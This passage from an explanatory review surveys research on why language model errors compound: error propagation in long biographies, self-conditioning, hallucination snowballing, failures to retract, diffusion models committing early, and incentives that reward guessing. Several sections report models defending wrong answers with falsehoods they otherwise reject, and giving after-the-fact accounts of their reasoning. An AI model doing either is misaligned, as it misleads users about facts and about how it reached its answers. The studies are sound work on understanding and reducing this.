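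Another program split each answer into short factual statements and checked each one against a Wikipedia page, then against Google results if the page did not support it. The program agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89 per cent of 786 statements. It found support for a smaller share of statements, a measure called precision, as answers grew longer. In biographies, precision was 94.5 per cent at 100 words, 92.2 per cent at 200 and 90.5 per cent at 500. In the other descriptions, it fell from 98.1 to 96.9 per cent.

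More opportunities for error cannot explain the fall in precision, because they would have left precision unchanged. Part of the fall may come from the checking, since longer biographies probably include more obscure details, which are harder to confirm even when true. Zhao and colleagues tested three other explanations on the biographies.

#### Error propagation

If errors cause later errors, false statements should tend to follow one another. Zhao and colleagues coded every true statement as 0 and every false one as 1, then calculated the correlation between statements at different distances. For statements k places apart in a series of N, with an average of x̄, the formula is

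r_k = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

where the upper sum runs from t = 1 to N − k and the lower from 1 to N. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring statements and close to zero for statements further apart.

With an error rate of 10 per cent, a correlation of 0.1 between neighbouring statements means that a statement has roughly a 19 per cent chance of being false after a false one and a 9 per cent chance after a true one. The risk roughly doubles after a false statement, but few statements follow a false one, so the overall error rate rises by only about one percentage point. The first error may not cause the second, since neighbouring statements often concern the same event, which the model may know little about. An effect that lasts for one statement would also reduce precision in short biographies almost as much as in long ones.

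To test for a causal effect, Zhao and colleagues made the first sentence of each biography less accurate and had GPT-4o continue from there. Harrison Ford's birthday, for instance, became July 14, 1943. The weights and the decoding rule stayed the same.

| Precision | First sentence | Second sentence | All sentences after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opening | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% |
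| Altered opening | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% |

The second sentence became half a point less accurate, while the rest of the biography became slightly more accurate overall. This is good evidence against a general decline after an early mistake. But the test was mild, because most statements in the altered sentences were still true and little in an actor's biography follows from his exact date of birth. A wrong profession might have reduced accuracy more.

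#### Long context

A model may also write less accurately because it has more text to take into account. To test this, Zhao and colleagues requested biographies with two sections and varied only the length of the first. The second was always about 200 words on the person's career. When the first section covered early life and grew from about 100 to 400 words, the precision of the career section went from 92.50 to 92.26 per cent. When the first section covered personal life and grew from about 150 to 450 words, the career section's precision went from 92.49 to 92.79 per cent.

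This result is also evidence against error propagation. A longer opening section would normally contain more false statements, but the career section that followed was no less accurate.

#### Running out of well-known facts

The remaining hypothesis, which Zhao and colleagues call facts exhaustion, is that the model first generates the details it has learned best and then turns to those it has learned less well. They compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words divided equally between two topics, and combined the results so that both conditions covered the same topics equally. Precision was 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points higher with two topics. For early life and personal life, for example, it was 85.35 per cent with two topics and 82.49 per cent with one.

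Zhao and colleagues did not rule out this hypothesis, and they consider it the main explanation for the decline. It also fits the original biographies in the table, where precision falls by five points between the first sentence and the second, because a first sentence usually contains the best-known facts about a person. On this account, later statements are less accurate because they are harder to get right, and they would have been just as hard without earlier errors.

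The evidence is indirect because Zhao and colleagues could not examine which facts GPT-4o had stored, and they studied only this model. One of their examples also fits the explanation poorly. In a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrongly stated that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. The 100-word version had dated his term from February 2010, so the model gave a different answer to a slightly different prompt rather than running out of facts about the appointment.

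### Models that see their own mistakes

Errors clearly cause further errors in some tasks. Sinha and colleagues built one in which the model needs no plan and no knowledge beyond the prompt. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user sends a word and the model must add its number to a running total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct answers are 88 and 57.

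Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. A model that answered 90 to "alarm" and 59 to "coach" would have made one mistake. This scoring separates new mistakes from old ones that the model carries forward.

They tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell over the conversation, which contradicts LeCun's assumption of a constant error rate e. The trends were the same at temperature 0.

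#### Errors placed in the history

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation with artificial ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer was correct, any decline since the first turn had to come from the length of the conversation. The length was the same in every case, so if accuracy also depended on the share of wrong answers, earlier errors had to be causing new ones.

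Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when all earlier answers were correct, and it fell further as the share of wrong earlier answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.

Larger models lost less accuracy as the text grew longer. Three with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy still fell when errors were present. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets models learn from examples in a prompt. A model trained to produce likely continuations will continue a pattern of correct answers and may also continue a pattern of mistakes.

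#### Thinking, forgetting and checking

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason in writing before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the text. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models approach each turn afresh. In the reasoning they inspected, the models did not refer back to their previous answers. Asking Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

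Gemma3-12B also stayed accurate for longer when it could see only the most recent turns, and the shorter the visible history, the better it did. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the model seeing fewer of its own mistakes, though the shorter input may itself account for some of the improvement. Hiding earlier turns works in this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from them, whereas the latest part of an essay rarely contains everything needed to continue it.

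Self-checking was less successful. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their last total and, if necessary, recalculate the entire sum before continuing. This helped Gemma 3 models at first, but accuracy collapsed once the checks filled the available context. Qwen3 models with reasoning hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check, which itself required another long sum.

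Reasoning also allowed models to complete many more steps within one answer. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5 was equally likely to make an error at every step and never corrected itself, its error rate was about 1 in 10,000 steps. An exponential decline that slow is compatible with LeCun's formula, but many long answers would still be correct.

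### One wrong value, many wrong lines

Keeping a running total requires a model to look up a number, add it and remember the result. In a follow-up study in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored such components separately. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning and with greedy decoding, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write its position in the sequence, copy a code and add two integers. If it had already seen the code, it had to report a duplicate instead.

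Over 20 runs, the counter was correct in all 8,000 steps. Errors in processing the current record (the code and the sum) stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 per cent per step, although the data do not rule out a moderate rise. Errors in recognising duplicates, however, rose from 0.19 per cent per step in the first half of a run to about 1.1 per cent in the second.

Much of this increase occurred because later items were harder, which also partly explains why accuracy fell in the biographies. Repeats that appeared 150 or 300 records after the original could occur only late in a run, and the model missed many of them. When the original was 5 or 40 records back, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats in the first half of the run and 4 of 100 in the second. It also began to report new codes as duplicates, perhaps because it had seen so many.

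Serval then inserted irrelevant text before each record. The counter now failed in all 20 runs and was wrong in 5,072 of 8,000 lines, while the error rate for processing the current record did not clearly change. The irrelevant text, not an earlier mistake, caused the first counter error, but the model rarely recovered from that error.

In another experiment, without the irrelevant text, Serval added 10 to the counter in one of the model's own answers. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message included the true value, the model returned to the right count within two steps. A single reminder, tested in a version with irrelevant text, produced a lasting correction in only some of the runs.

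This is a different effect from self-conditioning. After Serval changed the counter, every line was false, but the model still added 1 correctly each time, so Sinha and colleagues' scoring would have counted no new mistakes. One error can therefore make many later statements wrong without making the model less accurate at each step.

Serval studied only one family of models on one artificial task in French, and counting by ones is easier than keeping a running sum. But the results show that a single accuracy figure can hide opposite results for different parts of a task.

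### From running totals to statements of fact

These results apply best to statements that depend on earlier ones. If a biography gives the wrong birth year and then states how old the person was at an event, the age will probably be wrong too. The same applies to timelines, totals and AI agents' reports on work in several steps. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of agents on three more realistic benchmarks and judged that 20 to 48 per cent resembled self-conditioning. Some agents, for instance, kept repeating the same unsuccessful search. The researchers caution that the correctness of a step in such a task is often a matter of opinion.

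The results are weaker evidence about statements that don't depend on each other. Harrison Ford's films are the same whether or not a biography gets his birthday right. The prompt in the running-total task also contains every number the model needs, so a wrong answer means the model misused information it had. When a model writes a biography from memory, it may never have learned a fact, and error-free earlier text could not supply it.

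Zhao and colleagues' finding that an altered opening hardly mattered is therefore compatible with self-conditioning. Zhao and colleagues also changed only one sentence, whereas up to 100 per cent of the earlier answers were wrong in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. A biography that already contained 20 false statements might lead a model to invent more, even about unrelated matters, because more fiction would be a likely continuation.

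None of these studies tested whether early fabrications cause later, unrelated ones. Researchers could give a model biographies of the same length in which 0, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of the statements are false, then ask it to continue with facts that do not depend on any of those statements. They would have to request the same facts in every condition to rule out exhaustion. If precision fell as the share of false statements rose, early fabrications would be causing later ones. If precision stayed the same, self-conditioning would not extend to independent facts, and the lower precision of longer biographies would need another explanation, such as the one Zhao and colleagues prefer.

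## Committing to a wrong answer and then justifying it

Changing Harrison Ford's birthday hardly affected the rest of his biography, because little in it depended on the exact date. A justification, however, depends entirely on the answer it supports. If a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly, there is no sound argument for its answer, so it can only stop, take the answer back, or argue falsely. Snowballing occurs when the model supports its earlier wrong statement with further falsehoods, including falsehoods it rejects when asked about them separately.

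Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named this problem snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. In their main example, they asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. It is, but GPT-4 said it was not and offered 13 × 745 = 9677 as proof. (The product is 9685.) When they asked in a fresh session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no. They infer that GPT-4 wrote the false factorisation to stay consistent with its first answer, not because it lacked the relevant knowledge.

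### Too many steps for one token

Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing when two conditions are both met. First, the question leads the model to state its answer before explaining it, as people often do with yes-or-no questions. Second, the problem is "inherently sequential", meaning it takes more consecutive steps than the model can perform while producing one token. The model then has to guess, and because the guess stays in the context, a coherent explanation has to agree with it.

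The second condition comes from the theory of computation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer performs many calculations at once, but the layers run one after another, so the number of consecutive steps per token is the same for a hard question as for an easy one.

Some problems seem to need more steps as they get larger. To check whether a series of flights leads from city F to city I, one can look up where the flights from F go, then where the flights from those cities go, and so on. A longer route takes more rounds of lookups, and each round depends on the results of the one before.

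Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ when it produces a single token. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve these problems at any size. Route-finding is outside TC⁰ unless the class contains every problem a computer can solve with very little working memory, which would surprise most theorists. Writing out intermediate steps gets around the limit because the model runs through its layers again for each new token and the text stores the results so far.

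### Fifteen hundred yes-or-no questions

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 questions. The first asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and the correct answer was always yes. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights connected two of the cities. The correct answer in the second and third sets was always no.

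Zhang and colleagues tested ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 in April and May 2023 with greedy decoding. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 98.4 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and 95.7 per cent of GPT-4's. ChatGPT answered 39.87 per cent of the questions correctly and GPT-4 16.6 per cent. Every wrong answer came with a justification. They extracted the false claim from each one and asked the same model about it in a fresh session. Averaged over the three question sets, ChatGPT rejected 67 per cent of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent.

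In the conference version of the paper, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) added an open model, LLaMA-2-70B-chat, which rejected 94 per cent of its own false claims. They also repeated the tests of the two OpenAI models in March 2024. The table shows the share of questions each model got wrong and, in brackets, the share of the resulting false claims that it rejected.

| Model | Primes | Senators | Flights |
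|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 2023 | 68% (37%) | 31% (69%) | 82% (97%) |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 75% (93%) | 87% (74%) | 88% (94%) |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 50% (87%) | 53% (97%) | 97% (97%) |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 99% (97%) | 53% (90%) | 76% (93%) |

Changing the decoding rule hardly helped. GPT-4's average error rate was 83.4 per cent at temperature 0, 82.5 at 0.6 and 81.7 at 0.9. For LLaMA-2, beam search with a width of 10 lowered errors on primes from 50 to 35 per cent but raised errors on senators from 53 to 73 per cent, and the average over the three sets stayed at 66.7 per cent.

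These figures all come from models of 2023 and early 2024, and current models may do far better on the same questions.

### What the wrong answers establish

Because every question in a set has the same correct answer, accuracy depends heavily on which answer a model tends to give. A model that called every number composite would get all 500 primes wrong, yet it would be right about 89 per cent of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4 came close to doing this in March 2024, when it got 494 of the primes wrong. The test cannot show whether it could tell primes from composites at all, and 83 per cent is not an estimate of how often GPT-4 would err on a balanced set of such questions.

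However, a bias of this kind affects only the first word. GPT-4 still followed its "No" with the false claim that 13 × 745 is 9677, and the rejection rates count only what happened after a wrong answer. Nor could one general preference for yes or for no explain all three sets, since in 2023 GPT-4 wrongly answered no about most of the primes and yes about most of the senators and flights. Zhang and colleagues gave every question in a set the same correct answer so that a wrong answer would call for a specific claim they could check. They used only primes in the number set because a model that wrongly calls a number prime has no factors to invent.

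Another objection is that checking a factor is easier than testing for primality. Checking whether 13 divides 9677 takes one division, while ruling out every possible prime factor takes 25, so GPT-4 may have been able to do only the first. But Zhang and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on GPT-4 recognising 9677 as prime. They claim only that it wrote down a factorisation it was able to identify as wrong, and checking that factorisation takes the same arithmetic in an explanation as in a fresh session.

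A more serious weakness of the checks is that the correct answer to the decisive question was always no. The number does not divide 9677, the senator did not attend the college and the flight does not exist. A model that tends to answer no when asked whether one number divides another would seem to recognise false factors. Zhang and colleagues report no controls with true factors, real alumni or real flights.

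Some of their results count against this explanation. In 2023, ChatGPT accepted 63 per cent of its false factors, so it wasn't simply answering no. In one printed example, GPT-4 confirmed that John P. Hale had represented New Hampshire in the Senate before denying that the University of Pennsylvania was his alma mater. Yet the question about his alma mater only loosely matches GPT-4's original answer, which said that Hale graduated from Bowdoin College and later attended Pennsylvania's law school. Most people would take his alma mater to be Bowdoin.

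Snowballing also explains only the later falsehoods, because GPT-4's first word, "No", was already wrong before there was any mistake to justify. The complexity argument is meant to explain that first error, but it applies only to large enough problems, as Zhang and colleagues say in a footnote. There are 2,094 primes between 1,000 and 20,000, and a large model could in principle memorise them all. The argument doesn't cover the senator questions, since matching a list of senators against a list of alumni isn't a sequential problem of this kind.

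The best reply is that the error requires both conditions, since the model cannot find the answer in one step but answers at once anyway. It could instead begin with "Let me check", which would prevent both the wrong answer and the false argument for it. Why the model produces the wrong word rather than the right one at that point is a separate question, and the measurements of first tokens by Yeom and colleagues are more directly relevant to it.

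In a sharper experiment, researchers could make a model begin its answer with "Yes" for a randomly chosen half of the primes and "No" for the other half, let it continue, and count the false factorisations. They would also need to ask the model for the factors of the same numbers without a "Yes" or "No" first. If false factorisations were common only after "No", the first word would be causing them.

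### Reasoning before the answer

Zhang and colleagues also added "Let's think step by step" to each question. GPT-4's average error rate fell from 83 to 4 per cent and GPT-3.5's from 60 to 9 per cent. Neither model made any mistakes about senators. The weights were the same as before, so this result passes the test for a generation-time explanation. LLaMA-2's average error rate did not change, but its error rate on primes rose from 50 to 73 per cent.

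The improvement was also fragile. When Zhang and colleagues put three problems into each question, GPT-4 was wrong on 57 per cent of the questions and GPT-3.5 on 60 per cent, even with the same instruction. They found the models were again stating answers before working them out. They say all the numbers in the new prime questions were prime, but the example they print includes 2171, which is 13 × 167. If the questions given to the models contained the same mistake, some answers the researchers marked as wrong were right.

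Later work confirms that the order of answer and reasoning matters. *Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024) describes asking Claude whether 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Claude could answer correctly when it chose its own order and wrongly when told to give the result first. In the second case, it then argued for the wrong result. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a prompt designed to structure a model's reasoning stopped helping once the output had to begin with the conclusion. Developers often impose that order unintentionally, for example by requiring an output format that puts the summary before the data.

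Reasoning before answering can also do harm. A longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to abandon a right answer as well as a wrong one. In one task from *PRISM-Bench* (2025), models were more accurate at finding the first mistake in a worked solution to a visual puzzle when they answered directly. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) describes three cases in which a model judged a statement about an image correctly when it answered first but changed its verdict when it reasoned first. In one case, it replaced the question of whether a food was visible with whether the food was typical.

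A model that reasons before answering can still commit to an early mistake, because its first step can be wrong. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 wrote that three flights left city E, when there were only two, and then planned a route that used the third. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found the same problem in models trained to reason at length. Their final answers were significantly worse when the first step was flawed. The paper proposes sampling several first steps and continuing only from the good ones.

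### Consecutive fabrications in newer models

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for snowballing in long answers from Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama 3 models. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. This ratio rose to 1.71 in the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

Part of that rise is arithmetic, because the smallest model's claims were false 74 per cent of the time after a true claim, which capped its ratio at 1.35. But the gap in percentage points also grew, from about 6 (74 per cent after a true claim and 80 per cent after a false one) to about 21 (29 and 50 per cent). Larger models fabricated less often, and their fabrications were more concentrated in runs.

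As with the biographies, neighbouring claims may both be false because they concern the same obscure matter. Chakrabarti considered only answers that contained both true and false claims, which removes differences between whole topics but not between passages. To test for a causal effect, he used a stronger model to alter the original model's probabilities after a fabrication. The method made tokens less likely if the two models disagreed about them unusually strongly, while keeping the models' average disagreement constant. At the best setting for each model, the share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74 per cent.

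The size of this effect suggests that the wording after a fabrication matters a lot. But the stronger model's probabilities reflect its greater knowledge, and the method may have passed on some of that knowledge. Chakrabarti also didn't ask the models about the later claims separately, so these runs of false claims may not be snowballing in Zhang and colleagues' sense.

*MM-Snowball* (2026), a benchmark for models that discuss images, uses "snowballing" even more broadly. The questioner asks about an object that isn't in the picture, for example why it is running, and calls the object "it" in later turns. Because the first falsehood comes from the questioner, the benchmark tests whether a model accepts a false premise as well as whether it sticks to an earlier answer.

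### Taking an answer back

A model could stop a snowball by withdrawing the wrong answer. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, measured how often models do this without being asked to. They gave models requests such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City", for which Hillary Clinton is a wrong answer. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to separate questions, such as where Clinton was born, showed that the model had the facts to reject that answer. Then they placed the answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue.

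| Share of wrong answers retracted | Birthplaces and professions | Celebrities' parents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11% | 3% |
| Olmo2-7B | 13% | 1.5% |

The answers that the models retracted were usually wrong, so the retractions were not random. To find out why the models retracted so few answers, Yang and Jia trained a probe on their internal activations to separate right answers from wrong ones on other sets of questions. On the new answers, the probe was poor at telling right from wrong but good at predicting which ones the model would retract. In most cases, then, the model's internal state after a wrong answer resembled its state after a right one.

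This changes the explanation of why a model defends a claim against its better knowledge. The model can produce the fact that would refute the claim when asked separately, but that fact seems to have little influence while the model is writing. When Yang and Jia shifted the activations towards those typical of wrong answers, the models retracted more than 70 per cent of all their answers, right or wrong, partly because they kept writing after the answer. Without the shift, Llama-3.1-8B stopped straight after the answer in 74 per cent of cases on the first set of questions, so it could not retract it.

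Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared how models respond to the same mistake in their own reply and in a user's message. In the simplest case, the mistake is that 1 + 1 is 3. Harder cases contain a faulty step in the solution to a maths problem. For each model, Tsui calculated a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

If a model reaches the right answer 80 per cent of the time when the mistake is the user's but 28 per cent when the mistake is in its own reply, its blind spot is 65 per cent, the relative drop in accuracy. The average across 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5 per cent, and for Claude Sonnet 4 it was 41.4 per cent. These models corrected the error when it came from the user, so they were often able to correct it.

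Tsui had inserted those errors, however. In a second test, Tsui presented the models' own errors as someone else's, and the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. The models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment caught 67 to 94 per cent, but they were asked directly about a single claim, while Tsui's models had to notice an error that nobody had pointed to. Tsui's figure is also a minimum for the share of errors the models could recognise, since a model may fail to correct an error for reasons other than ignorance.

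Adding the word "Wait" after the inserted error reduced the blind spot by 89 per cent on average. It raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3 from 57 to 90 per cent, about the same as DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason. Every answer in the test was wrong, so the test could not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer, and its practical value depends on that. "Wait" may work partly by preventing the model from ending its reply. Tsui's two conditions also differed in whether the model had to continue, because an error in the user's message always gave it a new turn in which to respond.

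Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that training on wrong solutions followed by corrections might help, and Tsui's results support this idea. In five ordinary sets of post-training examples, the typical response contained no words such as "wait" or "hmm", whereas in one set written by reasoning models it contained 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections cut its blind spot by 76 per cent. The model improved on maths problems even though most of the examples had nothing to do with maths.

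Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot, just as self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing. Tsui also tested Qwen3 models with and without written reasoning, and the blind spot remained when they answered without it, even though the weights were the same. Yang and Jia reduced the problem through further training, after which the probe's readings matched the truth more closely. Failing to retract therefore depends partly on a model's training and partly on how it generates its answer.

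### Filling in the answer last

Masked diffusion language models allow a more direct test of commitment because they don't have to write from left to right. The model starts with a row of blanks. At each step it predicts a token for every blank, keeps the predictions with the highest probability, and predicts the others again at the next step. The answer can therefore appear first in the text even if the model fills it in last.

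In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve maths problems, giving the answer either before or after the reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, lost up to 67 per cent of its accuracy when the answer came first. LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, lost at most 14 per cent, and Dream-7B, a diffusion model adapted from a left-to-right one, lost up to 46 per cent.

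The delay was longer for harder problems. On a set of arithmetic problems, LLaDA filled in the answers to the easiest after about 10 of 256 steps and to the hardest after about 203. When Yu and colleagues forced it to work from left to right, the figures were 10 and 13. Even with the delay, LLaDA got only one of the hardest problems right.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) found in *Answer First, Reason Later* that diffusion models can also commit to an answer too early. In 74 per cent of its responses to competition maths problems, with room for 512 tokens, LLaDA-8B generated at least half of the reasoning after it had fixed the answer. Because the answer still appeared at the end, a reader would take that reasoning to have produced it.

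They then delayed the answer itself on 640 multiple-choice maths questions by blocking its position until about halfway through the process. For comparison, they blocked one token of the reasoning for the same period.

| Accuracy | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

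The weights and the question were the same in each case, so answering early must have caused some of the errors. This is the cleanest evidence for that half of the snowballing account. The effect may differ in size in ordinary use, because the models filled in the reserved position much earlier than they usually settle on an answer. The questions also required calculation rather than recall, and the experiment did not measure whether early answers led to false statements in the reasoning.

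LLaDA and Dream can generate tokens in different orders, but their standard versions can't revise tokens from earlier steps, as *NAVIRA* (2026) points out. In *Lost in Diffusion*, Guo and Tan (2026) found that these models fabricate more than left-to-right ones. On short factual questions, Dream-7B had a hallucination rate of 92.5 per cent, compared with 89.1 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, the model its developers started from. The rate was 95.1 per cent for LLaDA-8B and 85.9 per cent for Llama-3-8B, a model of similar design.

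Guo and Tan suggest that early errors become fixed and distort everything the model fills in around them. In some outputs, a stray number or programming term at a later position seemed to shift the whole text towards maths or code. But they did not test a version that could revise its tokens, and the conversion that produced Dream also changed its weights, so the higher rates may have other causes.

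Newer methods allow revision, with mixed success. LLaDA2.1 can replace a token it has already placed, but only when one alternative is probable enough. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) gives the example "He felt very purple". The model assigned "purple" a probability of 0.00002 but left it in place, because the probability was split among alternatives such as "sad" (0.12) and "happy" (0.11). The proposed solution is to turn the suspect token back into a blank. According to *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026), a wrong word also steers other positions towards text that agrees with it, while a blank does not.

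Other developers change the training instead. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) trains one model both to fill in blanks and to correct tokens it has already placed. Researchers could give such a model Zhang and colleagues' questions with revision switched on and then off. This would show whether the ability to delete an early "No" also removes the false factorisations.

### False support and false accounts of reasoning

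An explanation can also mislead by misreporting how the model reached its answer. Suppose the right option in every example in a prompt is (A), and this pattern leads the model to choose (A) for a new question. If the model then justifies (A) by the content of the question, it gives a false account of its own reasoning. Each statement in the justification may still be true, in which case the error has not snowballed.

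*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a model's final answer could be read from its activations before the model had written any reasoning, and that altering those activations could change the answer. Models steered to a wrong answer this way sometimes stated false premises that would have supported it, and sometimes stated true premises from which it did not follow. They also stated false premises that would not have supported the answer even if true.

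The false premises resemble snowballing, except that the wrong answer was not yet in the text. Asking a model to reason first may not help in such cases, because the model can build its reasoning around an answer it has in effect already chosen. The evidence is indirect, since altering the activations might itself interfere with recalling facts.

Rates of misreported reasoning therefore don't measure how often models fabricate. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* cites measurements in which 7 to 13 per cent of responses from models in commercial use showed after-the-fact rationalisation, but these don't show how many of the supporting statements were false. To detect snowballing, researchers check each supporting statement and ask the model about it separately. To detect a misreport, they change the factor that the explanation leaves out, such as the position of the right option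 in the examples, and see whether the answer changes. GPT-4's claim that 9677 equals 13 × 745 is clearly an example of snowballing. It is probably also a misreport, since nothing suggests that GPT-4 had found any factors of 9677 before it wrote "No".

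## The incentive explanation: training and grading that reward guessing

GPT-4 could have avoided both its wrong "No" about 9677 and the false factorisation that followed by writing "I'm not sure". According to the incentive explanation, models seldom write this because their training does little to reward it. Kalai and colleagues set out this explanation in a September 2025 preprint and in a peer-reviewed version published in *Nature* in April 2026. They argue that pretraining produces models that make claims they have no basis for, and that post-training has not fixed this because the usual tests give no credit for answers like "I'm not sure".

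### Why base models err

Kalai and colleagues show that a base model will normally make errors even if its training text contains no false statements. They compare writing a true statement with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is true. Some judgements, such as whether a word is spelled correctly, are easy to learn because they follow a pattern, but others have no pattern. In OpenAI's summary of the work, they give the example of sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to separate cats from dogs, but no amount of training will let it sort the animals by birthday.

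To connect the two tasks, they turn the language model into a judge. The judge accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. They then imagine testing the judge on a mixture, half of it true statements drawn from the same source as the training text and half of it false statements picked at random. The result is

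err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement generated by the model is false.
- err_iiv is the share of the mixture that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible true and false statements. For questions, they count the possible answers to each question.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the probability that those statements have in the source of the training text.

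Suppose a model has learned nothing about some people's birthdays and gives every date a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It misclassifies only the true dates, which makes err_iiv one half. Since no date is above the cut-off, δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7 per cent, which is almost exactly the model's real error rate of 364/365.

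The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. The judge accepts a false statement only if the model gave it a probability above 1/|E|. That statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test mixture, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's. The judge rejects a true statement when the model gave it a probability of 1/|E| or less. A calibrated model gives the statements at or below this cut-off the same total probability as the training source does, but the true ones among them can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest must go to false statements.

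### Facts that appear once

To turn the bound into a prediction, we need to know how many facts the model had no chance to learn. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only specimens of their species, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays appear only once, about 20 per cent of further statements from the same source will be about people whose birthdays are not in the training text. A base model should therefore get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

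The predicted errors concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. The model may have memorised every birthday it saw once, and those birthdays matter only because their number can be used to estimate how many others are missing. The proof, which Kalai and colleagues repeat in the supplement to the *Nature* version, relies on the training text containing no information about the missing dates. One can therefore imagine those dates being drawn at random after training, so no training method could teach the model to predict them.

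The full theorem has two further correction terms. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once and N is the number of training statements. If δ is zero and sr is 20 per cent, a million birthday statements guarantee an error rate of only about 8 per cent, while a hundred million guarantee about 18 per cent. So the simple version of the rule holds only for very large collections. Kalai and colleagues also show that the limit is nearly attainable, by a model that memorises every fact it sees and guesses at random about the rest.

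Language models guess because they imitate their training text. People who write about a birthday usually know it, so the training text contains many dates and few admissions of ignorance. A model that matches this text will state a date about as often as the text does, even for people it has never read about.

The theorem assumes that facts are unrelated to one another, that each can be written in only one way, and that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where either of the last two assumptions fails. Where facts are related, a model can learn the pattern and should make fewer errors. Calderon and colleagues found that real models also fail to recall some facts in their training text. These failures add errors that the theorem does not cover.

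### What miscalibration allows

A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, so the bound must allow for it. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai at MIT, explains how it does. The only statement above the cut-off is "I don't know". The model gives it a probability of 1, but it is rare in the training text, so δ is close to 1 and the bound no longer excludes any error rate. A model that only repeats true statements from its training text also makes no errors. Its δ is the probability of all the true statements it never saw, which cancels the predicted error rate.

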